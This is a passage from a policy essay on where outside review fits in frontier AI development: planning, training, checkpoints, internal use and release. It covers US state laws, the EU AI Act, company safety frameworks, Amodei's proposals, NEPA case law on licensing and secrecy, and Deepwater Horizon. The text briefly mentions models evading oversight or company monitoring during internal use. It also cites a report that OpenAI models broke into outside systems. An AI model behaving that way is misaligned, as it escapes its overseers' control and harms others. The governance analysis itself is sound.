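In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027 ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and left mostly a duty to publish and report.

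These laws rely heavily on the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, note that legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer decides most of its contents, so a company with a weak framework can comply without doing much. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about the cost of five hours of the training run in the earlier examples.

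### Planning

A company can set a budget, order chips and choose a model's design without first studying the risks. California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model. A company that has already trained such a model therefore has duties under the law, but none of them concerns its plans for the next one.

The EU comes closest to covering this stage. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends because they reserve their computing in advance.

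The second condition can make the notice due much earlier. The planned run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations would cross the EU threshold on its third day. If the company counted its two weeks from then, the notice could arrive on day 17, after a quarter of the computing was done. If it counted from the day it settled the plan, it would have to give notice before training or shortly after training began. Even then, the company would only have to tell the Commission that a large model is coming. It would not have to forecast any harm or wait for a reply.

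### The start of training

Under the Code of Practice, a company may continue developing a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. This is the nearest thing in current rules to a decision before training.

The Code's legal backing is also uncertain at this stage. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks that arise from developing them. Once a company releases a model, the Commission can reasonably ask how it handled those earlier risks. A company that trained a dangerous model and never released it could argue that the exemption covered everything it had done.

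The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would determine the pace of development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as rewritten in April 2025, requires safeguards during development only for models that reach "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels.

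On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

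The six-week delay is nearly half as long as the average gap between Anthropic's 2025 releases, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will hardly slow AI progress. In its model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues during those six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

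A developer has to settle security before training starts. If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise, because slowing the industry was not the main purpose. The delay's obvious weakness as a form of review is that Anthropic chose the standard and will decide in January whether it has met it.

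Amodei would like the law to require more. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier generally. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

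Lifland supports the blocking power, but expects disputes over it because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle them. He would rather limit how much computing companies may use for AI research, since officials could enforce that limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that the leading companies will shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei's outline covers only companies near the frontier, which weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because a small company would fall under the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

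A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established "clear rules and model review processes", according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. People who tried to evade the pause or the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

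The sponsors' summary of the bill describes a general pause that would end once the agency had its rules and review processes in place. It does not mention a permit for each training run. The agency might decide to require permits at that point, or it might only monitor models and order companies to remove dangerous abilities.

The pause would be simpler to apply than the ban. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers cannot reliably predict before training whether a model will meet that definition, so officials could enforce the ban with confidence only against a model that already existed. By then, the danger the sponsors want to prevent might already be present.

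Lifland and his colleagues also want an early pause, to give safety research more time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint agreement. They would resume development if China refused. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian governments might build the most powerful systems first and because people would lose the benefits of AI. Both sides are guessing how China would respond, with little evidence. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

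### Checkpoints

The Code of Practice calls for companies to test their models at planned "trigger points" and to explain in their frameworks how they chose those points. A company can define the points by time, computing, stage of development, or the tools and users a model is about to get. A good supplemental review would need a similar mix of triggers. But the tests can be lighter than the Code's full evaluations, and training can continue without anyone outside the company seeing the results.

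Company policies differ in what triggers a new assessment. Anthropic's earlier policy called for one after a fourfold increase in *effective* computing, which counts better training methods as well as more chips, or after six months of improvements to a model. Suppose the company in the examples used 4 × 10²⁵ operations for its last model and has not improved its methods since. The new run would reach a fourfold increase on about day 46 of 69. If the methods had become twice as efficient, the run would reach that point on day 23.

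The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives a larger role to risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. These reports are useful for describing the company's overall position, but a 69-day training run could begin and end between two of them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" tests, which evaluators repeat at intervals to find out whether a model is approaching a dangerous ability. This is a sensible way to catch gradual change, but it gives less protection against abilities that appear suddenly.

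In September 2026 the US government got the largest companies to promise some outside scrutiny during training. President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term the president now prefers to AI). The companies agreed to four layers of control, the first of which was to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An internal team would check that the controls worked, and an independent auditor or evaluator would check again. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

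The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although its text states that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

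Even if every company keeps its word, the outside auditor has a narrow job under the accord. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and a control can operate as intended while the model becomes more dangerous. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company ran all its planned hacking tests on a checkpoint and recorded the scores correctly. The company would still decide whether to continue training given those scores.

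Evaluators embedded in a company would see more. In his first essay on this, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, which gives outsiders the earlier access to models that Apollo Research called for.

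Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) objects that bank regulation works only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, and argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. The November outline partly addresses the first objection, since it would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government act on what they find. Until a law does that, an evaluator who disagrees with the company can report the problem but cannot hold the model back.

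### Internal use

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as release. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the danger that a model will evade oversight during internal use, and describe how the company protects unreleased weights.

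Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The office therefore learns something about unreleased models, but the summary can arrive weeks after employees have started using a model, and the office has no power to stop them.

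EU law is less clear about internal use. The AI Act's preamble suggests that a company does not put a model on the market by using it for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to help engineers design its successor might therefore not count as being on the market. If the company later releases it as a product, the full set of duties applies, but only after the internal use has ended.

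OpenAI's framework covers some agents that the company uses only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in ability. Google DeepMind extended its reviews in 2025 to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Before such a deployment, its staff are supposed to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are low enough. Under both policies, the company's own employees approve the use.

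Amodei has proposed requiring a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of the next one. Under the proposal, a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland's group estimated the effects of such waits if the industry started them in January 2027 and applied them to every improved model. The results are medians and are very uncertain.

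| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A wait has a larger effect than the six-week training delay partly because it recurs with each model. In 2025, Anthropic released models at a pace of one every 93 days. At that pace, a 90-day wait would give researchers only three days with the newest model before its successor was ready. The rest of the time, they would be using the previous model.

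The wait is useful in a staged review because the company cannot argue that it has already passed. Outsiders can check the dates and, with access to the company's computers, see what people used the model for. But the wait is weaker than a hold point, since the company may proceed when the time runs out even if nobody has tested anything. Fourteen days is also very short, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. Sixty days would allow a small biology trial or a serious attempt to get around the company's monitoring, if the evaluators had prepared before the model was finished.

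### Release

Existing rules are strictest at release. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and it normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. The company can release the model without waiting for the Commission to approve the report, but the Commission can later investigate, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw the model.

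Withdrawing a model does little once a company has published its weights. California's law has a similar gap. It counts both selling access to a model and letting others copy it as deployment, and requires a public report by the time of either. The company must summarize its risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

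New York's law also requires safety incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Faster reports would help reviewers reopen an assessment sooner. Illinois adds the first state requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. At the recent pace, a company would release about four models between audits, so an auditor would usually examine decisions the company had already carried out.

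Senior executives at the companies generally make the final decision. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. Anthropic's policy has given the decision to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer, while Google DeepMind refers it to internal governance bodies. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

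Advisers without the power to refuse may be ignored. Basu notes a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. An outside reviewer might have misjudged those warnings too, but would not have been protecting a product schedule.

Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, the federal government gets 30 days to test the most powerful models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after the industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Participation is voluntary and the threshold for inclusion is classified, Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Keeping the threshold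 secret may deny attackers useful information, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company submitted a model that it should have.

Making the test compulsory would not by itself create a hold point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a framework that would require the government's AI testing center, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. This rule is the opposite of the default in the deferral register, and it rewards developers for submitting models that take a long time to test.

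A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would forbid a company to deploy an advanced model unless it took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill did not set a standard that the model had to pass.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which need technical approval before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outside evaluators would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The evaluators could work for an agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable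 risk.

The same essay cites Collingridge's dilemma. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules. Five months later he wanted them to apply from the start of training. His argument for waiting was reasonable at the time, but the main dangers moved from released products to internal systems faster than legislatures usually act, which makes it difficult to fix the right stage for review in a statute.

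Company and state rules would continue alongside a federal law of this kind. According to Anthropic's summary of its proposal, California and New York already require developers to publish frameworks and reports on their models. The proposal would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability for carelessness because it had followed the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The case for leaving room to the states is fairly strong while the federal test is voluntary. If a federal agency gained real power to approve models, a second approval in each state would add delay and probably improve safety less than the federal one.

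### Where no outsider has to review the model

The table compares binding rules with the main proposals. The third column counts only people outside the company who must examine the particular model *before* it enters the stage. It treats the Code of Practice as binding on companies that have signed it, and leaves out voluntary tests.

| Stage | What the company must do now | Required outside reviewer | What proposals would add |
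|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Notify the EU once it knows a model will cross the threshold | **None** | No specific review |
| Start of training | Judge the risks acceptable under the EU Code; follow its published framework in California | **None** | Amodei: a company risk assessment and government power to block training. Sanders and Casar: a pause until an agency has review rules |
| Checkpoints | Run lighter tests at points it has chosen, under the EU Code | **None** | Amodei: compulsory embedded evaluators |
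| Internal use | Explain how it reviews extensive internal use and send California periodic summaries | **None** | Amodei: a risk assessment, a 60- to 90-day wait before use in capabilities research, and government power to block |
| Release | Complete a full assessment under the EU Code; publish a report in California | **EU:** independent evaluators, with exceptions. **US:** none | Amodei: compulsory outside testing and government power to block release |

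## Power to halt training, court review and secrecy

A law that makes a developer study a training run does not by itself let anyone stop the run. NEPA requires only the study, as in the ski resort case, and the power to refuse a project has to come from another law. Opponents can use NEPA to delay work only when an agency has skipped the study or done it badly, and even then they have to persuade a judge.

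### What a judge can stop under NEPA

Until an agency finished its impact statement, CEQ's regulations used to bar it from taking any step that would harm the environment or "limit the choice of reasonable alternatives". Justice Alito quoted these limits in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). An agency that ignored them could keep working until a court intervened. CEQ rescinded them in 2025 with the rest of its regulations.

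Courts had become less willing to intervene two years before *Monsanto*. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups sued to restrict the Navy's use of sonar that can injure whales and dolphins. The Navy had planned 14 training exercises off southern California and written a 293-page assessment that found no significant harm, but it had not prepared a full impact statement. Lower courts thought it probably had to, and ordered it to shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted that order. It held that a challenger must show that irreparable harm is *likely*, not merely possible. It added that even if the groups had shown this, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals.

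This test suits AI poorly. If a training run carried a 2 percent chance of an accident that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, yet a judge could fairly call the harm unlikely. The justices noted that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years, so this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". Challengers could argue that a frontier training run is much closer to being such an activity. The government could reply, as the Navy did, that a delay would weaken national defense.

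*Monsanto* concerned alfalfa genetically engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The Agriculture Department deregulated it in 2005 after a short study. A trial judge found that the department should have written a full environmental impact statement, because bees might carry the new gene into other farmers' fields and weeds might become resistant. The judge canceled the decision, forbade partial deregulation, and banned nearly all new planting nationwide until the department finished the statement.

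Alito, writing for seven of the eight justices who took part, threw out both bans. A judge who finds a NEPA violation may not put a "thumb on the scales" in favor of stopping work. The challengers must show irreparable injury that money cannot compensate, and the judge must weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Monsanto still could not immediately resume selling seed. Neither the company nor the government had contested the cancellation of the 2005 decision. Under a separate plant-protection law, the department presumes that certain engineered plants are pests until it decides otherwise, so the alfalfa was regulated again and growers mostly could not plant it. That presumption did more to stop the planting than NEPA did. A company that trains a model with its own money faces no such presumption, so it could continue training even if a court canceled its review. Even in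 federal permitting, the law signed in December 2026 reportedly limits judges to sending a flawed review back for correction.

### A license before work starts

Under a licensing system, nobody may start without permission. The Tennessee Valley Authority needs one permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build its reactor at Clinch River and a separate license to run it. If its studies are poor, it has to wait, and opponents don't have to prove that harm is likely. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) model federal approval of AI training and release on the approval of nuclear plants, aircraft and new drugs.

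A license also changes who is harmed by delay. If an agency or court is slow to enforce a duty to study, the public bears the risk in the meantime, whereas a slow licensing agency harms the developer and anyone who would have benefited from the model. Licensing officials are likely to be somewhat too cautious, because they will be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while few people will notice a useful one that never appeared.

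Mark and Scher conclude that no American agency could license AI training today. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write AI standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, which exists mainly to secure supplies for defense. Mark and Scher doubt that the act would allow the government to keep models off the market.

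Congress would therefore have to pass a statute that clearly covers the start of training as well as release. But a very specific statute would soon be out of date. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggest that legislators state the law's purpose, schedule regular reviews of its thresholds, and name a body with the expertise to update them. The stated purpose would limit how far officials could extend their own power, for example by confining updates to the most advanced models.

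The ordinary process for writing federal rules is much too slow. By Mark and Scher's figures, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, public comment takes 30 to 180 days, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. The total is 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. At Anthropic's 2025 pace, a company would release two or three models in that time. Approval of the forms that collect information from companies can take another 268 days, if every step Mark and Scher list runs its full length.

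Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of this. But the comment period also lets outsiders object to a bad rule before it takes effect. Congress could keep it for the first set of rules and exempt only later changes to tests and thresholds.

The agency would also owe companies a fair procedure, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food, and they could probably do the same with a dangerous model.

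How much procedure a company is owed depends partly on the rights it already has. A developer that has spent $330 million on a training run might argue that it is entitled to finish. Mark and Scher advise regulators to begin approval while the model is still an idea, define what each license allows, and let licenses expire. They leave open whether the government would have to compensate a company for a model it could not release.

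### Does a hold point restrain speech?

Developers could also argue that a hold point violates the First Amendment. Bartholdi (2026) makes this argument broadly in *AI + 1A*, claiming that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data, decides what a model should aim for, and designs its guardrails. On this view, withholding a license for a model is uncomfortably similar to withholding one for a newspaper.

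Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text people produce with a model, but probably not the weights, which are machine instructions that no one can read. Even if courts did protect models, the government could require a license if it set clear standards, decided promptly, allowed appeals to a court, and accepted the burden of justifying a refusal. A licensing system that ignored content would not need all of these safeguards.

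Safety tests are hard to separate from content, because evaluators judge a model largely by the text it produces. Retraining a model to pass may also change what it says on unrelated subjects. If a court treated the tests as rules about content, the government would have to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think preventing help with biological weapons could meet this standard. They are less sure about loss of control, which some judges might find too abstract.

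Research papers have more legal protection than models. To block a paper, the government must show that publishing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

A hold point before training is probably the easiest kind to defend, because it limits what a company does with a data center and leaves its staff free to write and publish. Blocking the release of weights would be harder to defend, and blocking papers would be hardest.

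The deferral register holds a model back by default when time runs out. This could conflict with the safeguards for speech, which call for a prompt decision and put the burden on the government. For releases, Congress could give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 60 days after it receives a complete file, to approve the model or refuse it with evidence that a court can examine. If the company had failed to supply its evidence, the model would stay where it was.

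### Who could sue, and over what

A company refused a license could sue, but outsiders who thought an approval careless would have to show that it caused them a concrete injury that a court could remedy. The farmers in *Monsanto* did so without proving that the engineered gene had reached their crops. They would have to pay to test their seed, and one had begun contracting with growers abroad to ensure a pure supply. Monsanto objected that NEPA does not exist to protect anyone from commercial harm. The justices answered that the spread of the gene was also an environmental harm.

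By analogy, a hospital that had to strengthen its computer defenses because of a new AI model might be able to sue. But federal courts do not count money spent guarding against a remote danger as an injury, so the hospital would need evidence of a real threat. Someone who feared that AI would end civilization would have a harder time, since judges tend to find such fears too speculative.

Under the usual standard, the judge would ask whether the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. The judge would not repeat the agency's tests. Courts would probably also defer to the agency on where one AI program ends and another begins, as *Seven County* requires under NEPA. An agency that refused one developer more often than others would need records showing that it had applied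 the same standards to all of them.

Critics of environmental lawsuits say that opponents use them to delay projects and that competitors can do the same. The alfalfa case partly supports them. Two conventional seed farms were among the plaintiffs, and the planting ban lasted more than three years before the Supreme Court lifted it. AI companies would have a stronger motive to sue rivals. At the earlier estimate of $4.8 million a day, a 30-day halt to a training run costs $144 million. If a rival gained a tenth of that, or $14.4 million, a $2 million lawsuit would be worth filing even with a 14 percent chance of success.

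Defenders reply that agencies would have little reason to do honest studies if nobody could sue. Gwyn (2011), in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, describes NEPA's procedural requirements as the law's only real force and argues that the Supreme Court has started to weaken them. The alfalfa case also supports the defenders. The opponents waited about eight months to sue and did not ask for a temporary ban, and by the time they won, more than 3,000 farmers had planted an estimated 220,000 acres, a much slower spread than a published AI model would have.

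An AI law could still allow lawsuits but make them less useful for delay. It might give challengers 30 days to sue and the court 60 days to decide, and let only people who face a safety risk bring a case. A halt would cover only the disputed stage. The Agriculture Department had proposed a similar approach for the alfalfa. Farmers would have been able to keep planting during the study if they kept the crop away from other alfalfa and cleaned their equipment. A disputed model could likewise keep running on a sealed network.

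### A study that nobody may see

Outsiders can hardly challenge a review they are not allowed to read. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The Navy had built 48 earth-covered ammunition magazines at West Loch, on Oahu, after a short study that found no significant environmental effect. The magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade anyone to confirm or deny that they did. Local opponents said the study had ignored the danger of an accident near three airfields. An appeals court told the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" impact statement that would discuss nuclear weapons at the site without admitting any were there.

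The justices rejected this invention. Congress had made publication of impact statements subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts military secrets. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it might have to write a statement "solely for internal purposes". But no court could find out whether the Navy had made such a proposal, so its compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

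Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the majority had understated the Navy's duties. Military regulations required officials to put secrets in annexes where feasible, so that the public could read the rest. *Application of NEPA to nuclear weapons production, storage, and testing* warns that the secrecy exemption may obstruct environmental review without good reason. At West Loch, the public could not learn whether a full study existed.

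There are good reasons to keep parts of an AI review secret. A detailed account of a model's knowledge of pathogens could help a terrorist, a map of the company's computer defenses could help a thief, and the training method may be worth billions of dollars to a rival. None of these reasons justifies hiding that a review took place, who did it, or what they decided.

### A public summary and a confidential file

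An AI agency could follow Blackmun's approach by splitting the record. The table applies this approach to the training run and deferral register in the earlier examples.

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential technical file | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations planned; actual total afterward | Chip records and model design | Whether the total fits the company's known chips and power supply |
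| Biology trial | 400 volunteers, the pass standard, the overall result and the laboratory's name | Tasks, transcripts and detailed scores | Whether the trial was large enough, and whether the laboratory confirms the result |
| Security of the weights | Number of people with access, who tested the defenses, and pass or fail | Weak points and repairs | Whether a later theft contradicts the result |
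| Postponed questions | Each question, its deadline and its default | Details that would reveal a weakness | Whether the company released the model before anyone answered |
| Decision | Date, conditions and any dissent | Full reasons | Whether the company's products respect the conditions |

On the day of the decision, the agency could also publish a hash of the confidential file, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later altered a test score in the file, the code would no longer match. A judge could read the file in private, so that secrecy would not prevent court review as it did in the West Loch case. The agency should decide what stays secret, since a company might otherwise classify an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

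Most outsiders still could not tell whether the evaluators had asked good questions. The agency could let a second group of vetted specialists repeat a random sample of the tests, and rely partly on employees to report problems. Weil and colleagues want the law to protect employees who disclose a danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law or a company policy. A law that protected only employees who reported policy breaches would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies.

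The public summary raises a separate free-speech problem because it forces a company to publish something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts use three tests. Most laws pass the lenient test, which applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in a commercial setting. Under a stricter test for commercial speech, courts consider whether the law demands more than necessary. The strictest test applies to other kinds of speech, and most laws fail it.

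Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company claims that the law takes its trade secrets, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own data to be unusually sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. On the free speech claim, he applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win later. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their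 training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Bernal's reasoning may not help an early AI review. In the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. Before training, there is no model to use. The public summary at that stage should therefore be short and state only facts about the planned run.

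Making a company publish its opinion of a danger is legally riskier than making it publish facts. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk. Moving such opinions to the confidential file might not solve the problem. The same court blocked a California law that required online services to assess risks to children, even though those assessments went to state officials and not to the public. It would be safer for the company to supply the facts and the agency's staff to write the risk assessment.

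### Capture and money already spent

That division of labor would also make the review more independent. *Major NEPA Cases* describes a similar one in the rules at issue in the *Calvert Cliffs* decision of 1971. Companies that wanted to build or run a nuclear plant wrote an environmental report, and the AEC's staff wrote a separate statement. The court still found the rules inadequate because the licensing boards could ignore the staff's statement unless someone raised the issue. An AI agency's decision-makers would have to answer their staff's assessment in writing.

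Paying outside evaluators without compromising their independence is a harder problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would employ the evaluators Anthropic has invited in. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, while evaluators who earn as much from Anthropic's investors will not be independent. Karpf compares the second group to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

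Putting a government agency in charge of the evaluators would help but would not be enough. The Atomic Energy Commission was a public body, yet it promoted the reactors it licensed. Congress could bar an AI agency from promoting AI and charge every large developer a fee to pay for evaluators the agency chose. It could also make evaluators wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed. The wait would discourage some good applicants, so the agency would have to pay well.

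Even an honest reviewer will hesitate to waste a large investment. The trial judge in *Monsanto* let farmers who had already bought the engineered seed plant it until the end of March 2007, to spare them a loss. An AI agency would face similar pressure if a company had already signed its chip contracts. The law could state that money spent before approval gives the company no right to approval, and forbid the agency to count that money in the model's favor. It could also require the company to show, before it signs, how else it would use the chips if the agency refused.

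## How staged environmental review has performed

The best-known failure of staged review in the United States happened in offshore drilling, where judges had let some of the largest questions wait for later stages. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's exploratory Macondo well in almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and later sank. Eleven workers died, and engineers did not cap the well until mid-July. According to the official estimate in Alexander's *The 2010 Oil Spill* (2011), a report for Congress, 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked and crews captured 800,000. A federal judge later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf.

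### The reviews before the Macondo blowout

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed and approved the drilling, wrote two full impact statements and a shorter assessment before BP had the lease. It had also studied deepwater drilling in general seven years earlier. CEQ's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) traced the whole sequence four months after the explosion. The table combines that account with Alexander's.

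| Stage | Date | Type of review | Spill considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling in general | May 2000 | Assessment | A blowout that might take up to 120 days to stop |
| Five-year national program | April 2007 | Full statement | 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline |
| Eleven lease sales in the Gulf | April 2007 | Full statement | 4,600 barrels |
| Lease Sale 206, which included BP's block | October 2007 | Assessment | Relied on the lease-sale statement |
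| BP's exploration plan | Spring 2009 | Categorical exclusion | No analysis |
| Drilling permits | May 2009 to April 2010 | Categorical exclusion | No analysis |
| **What happened** | April to July 2010 | | **4.9 million barrels** |

The leak was about 1,000 times the largest spill that MMS had modeled for the lease sales.

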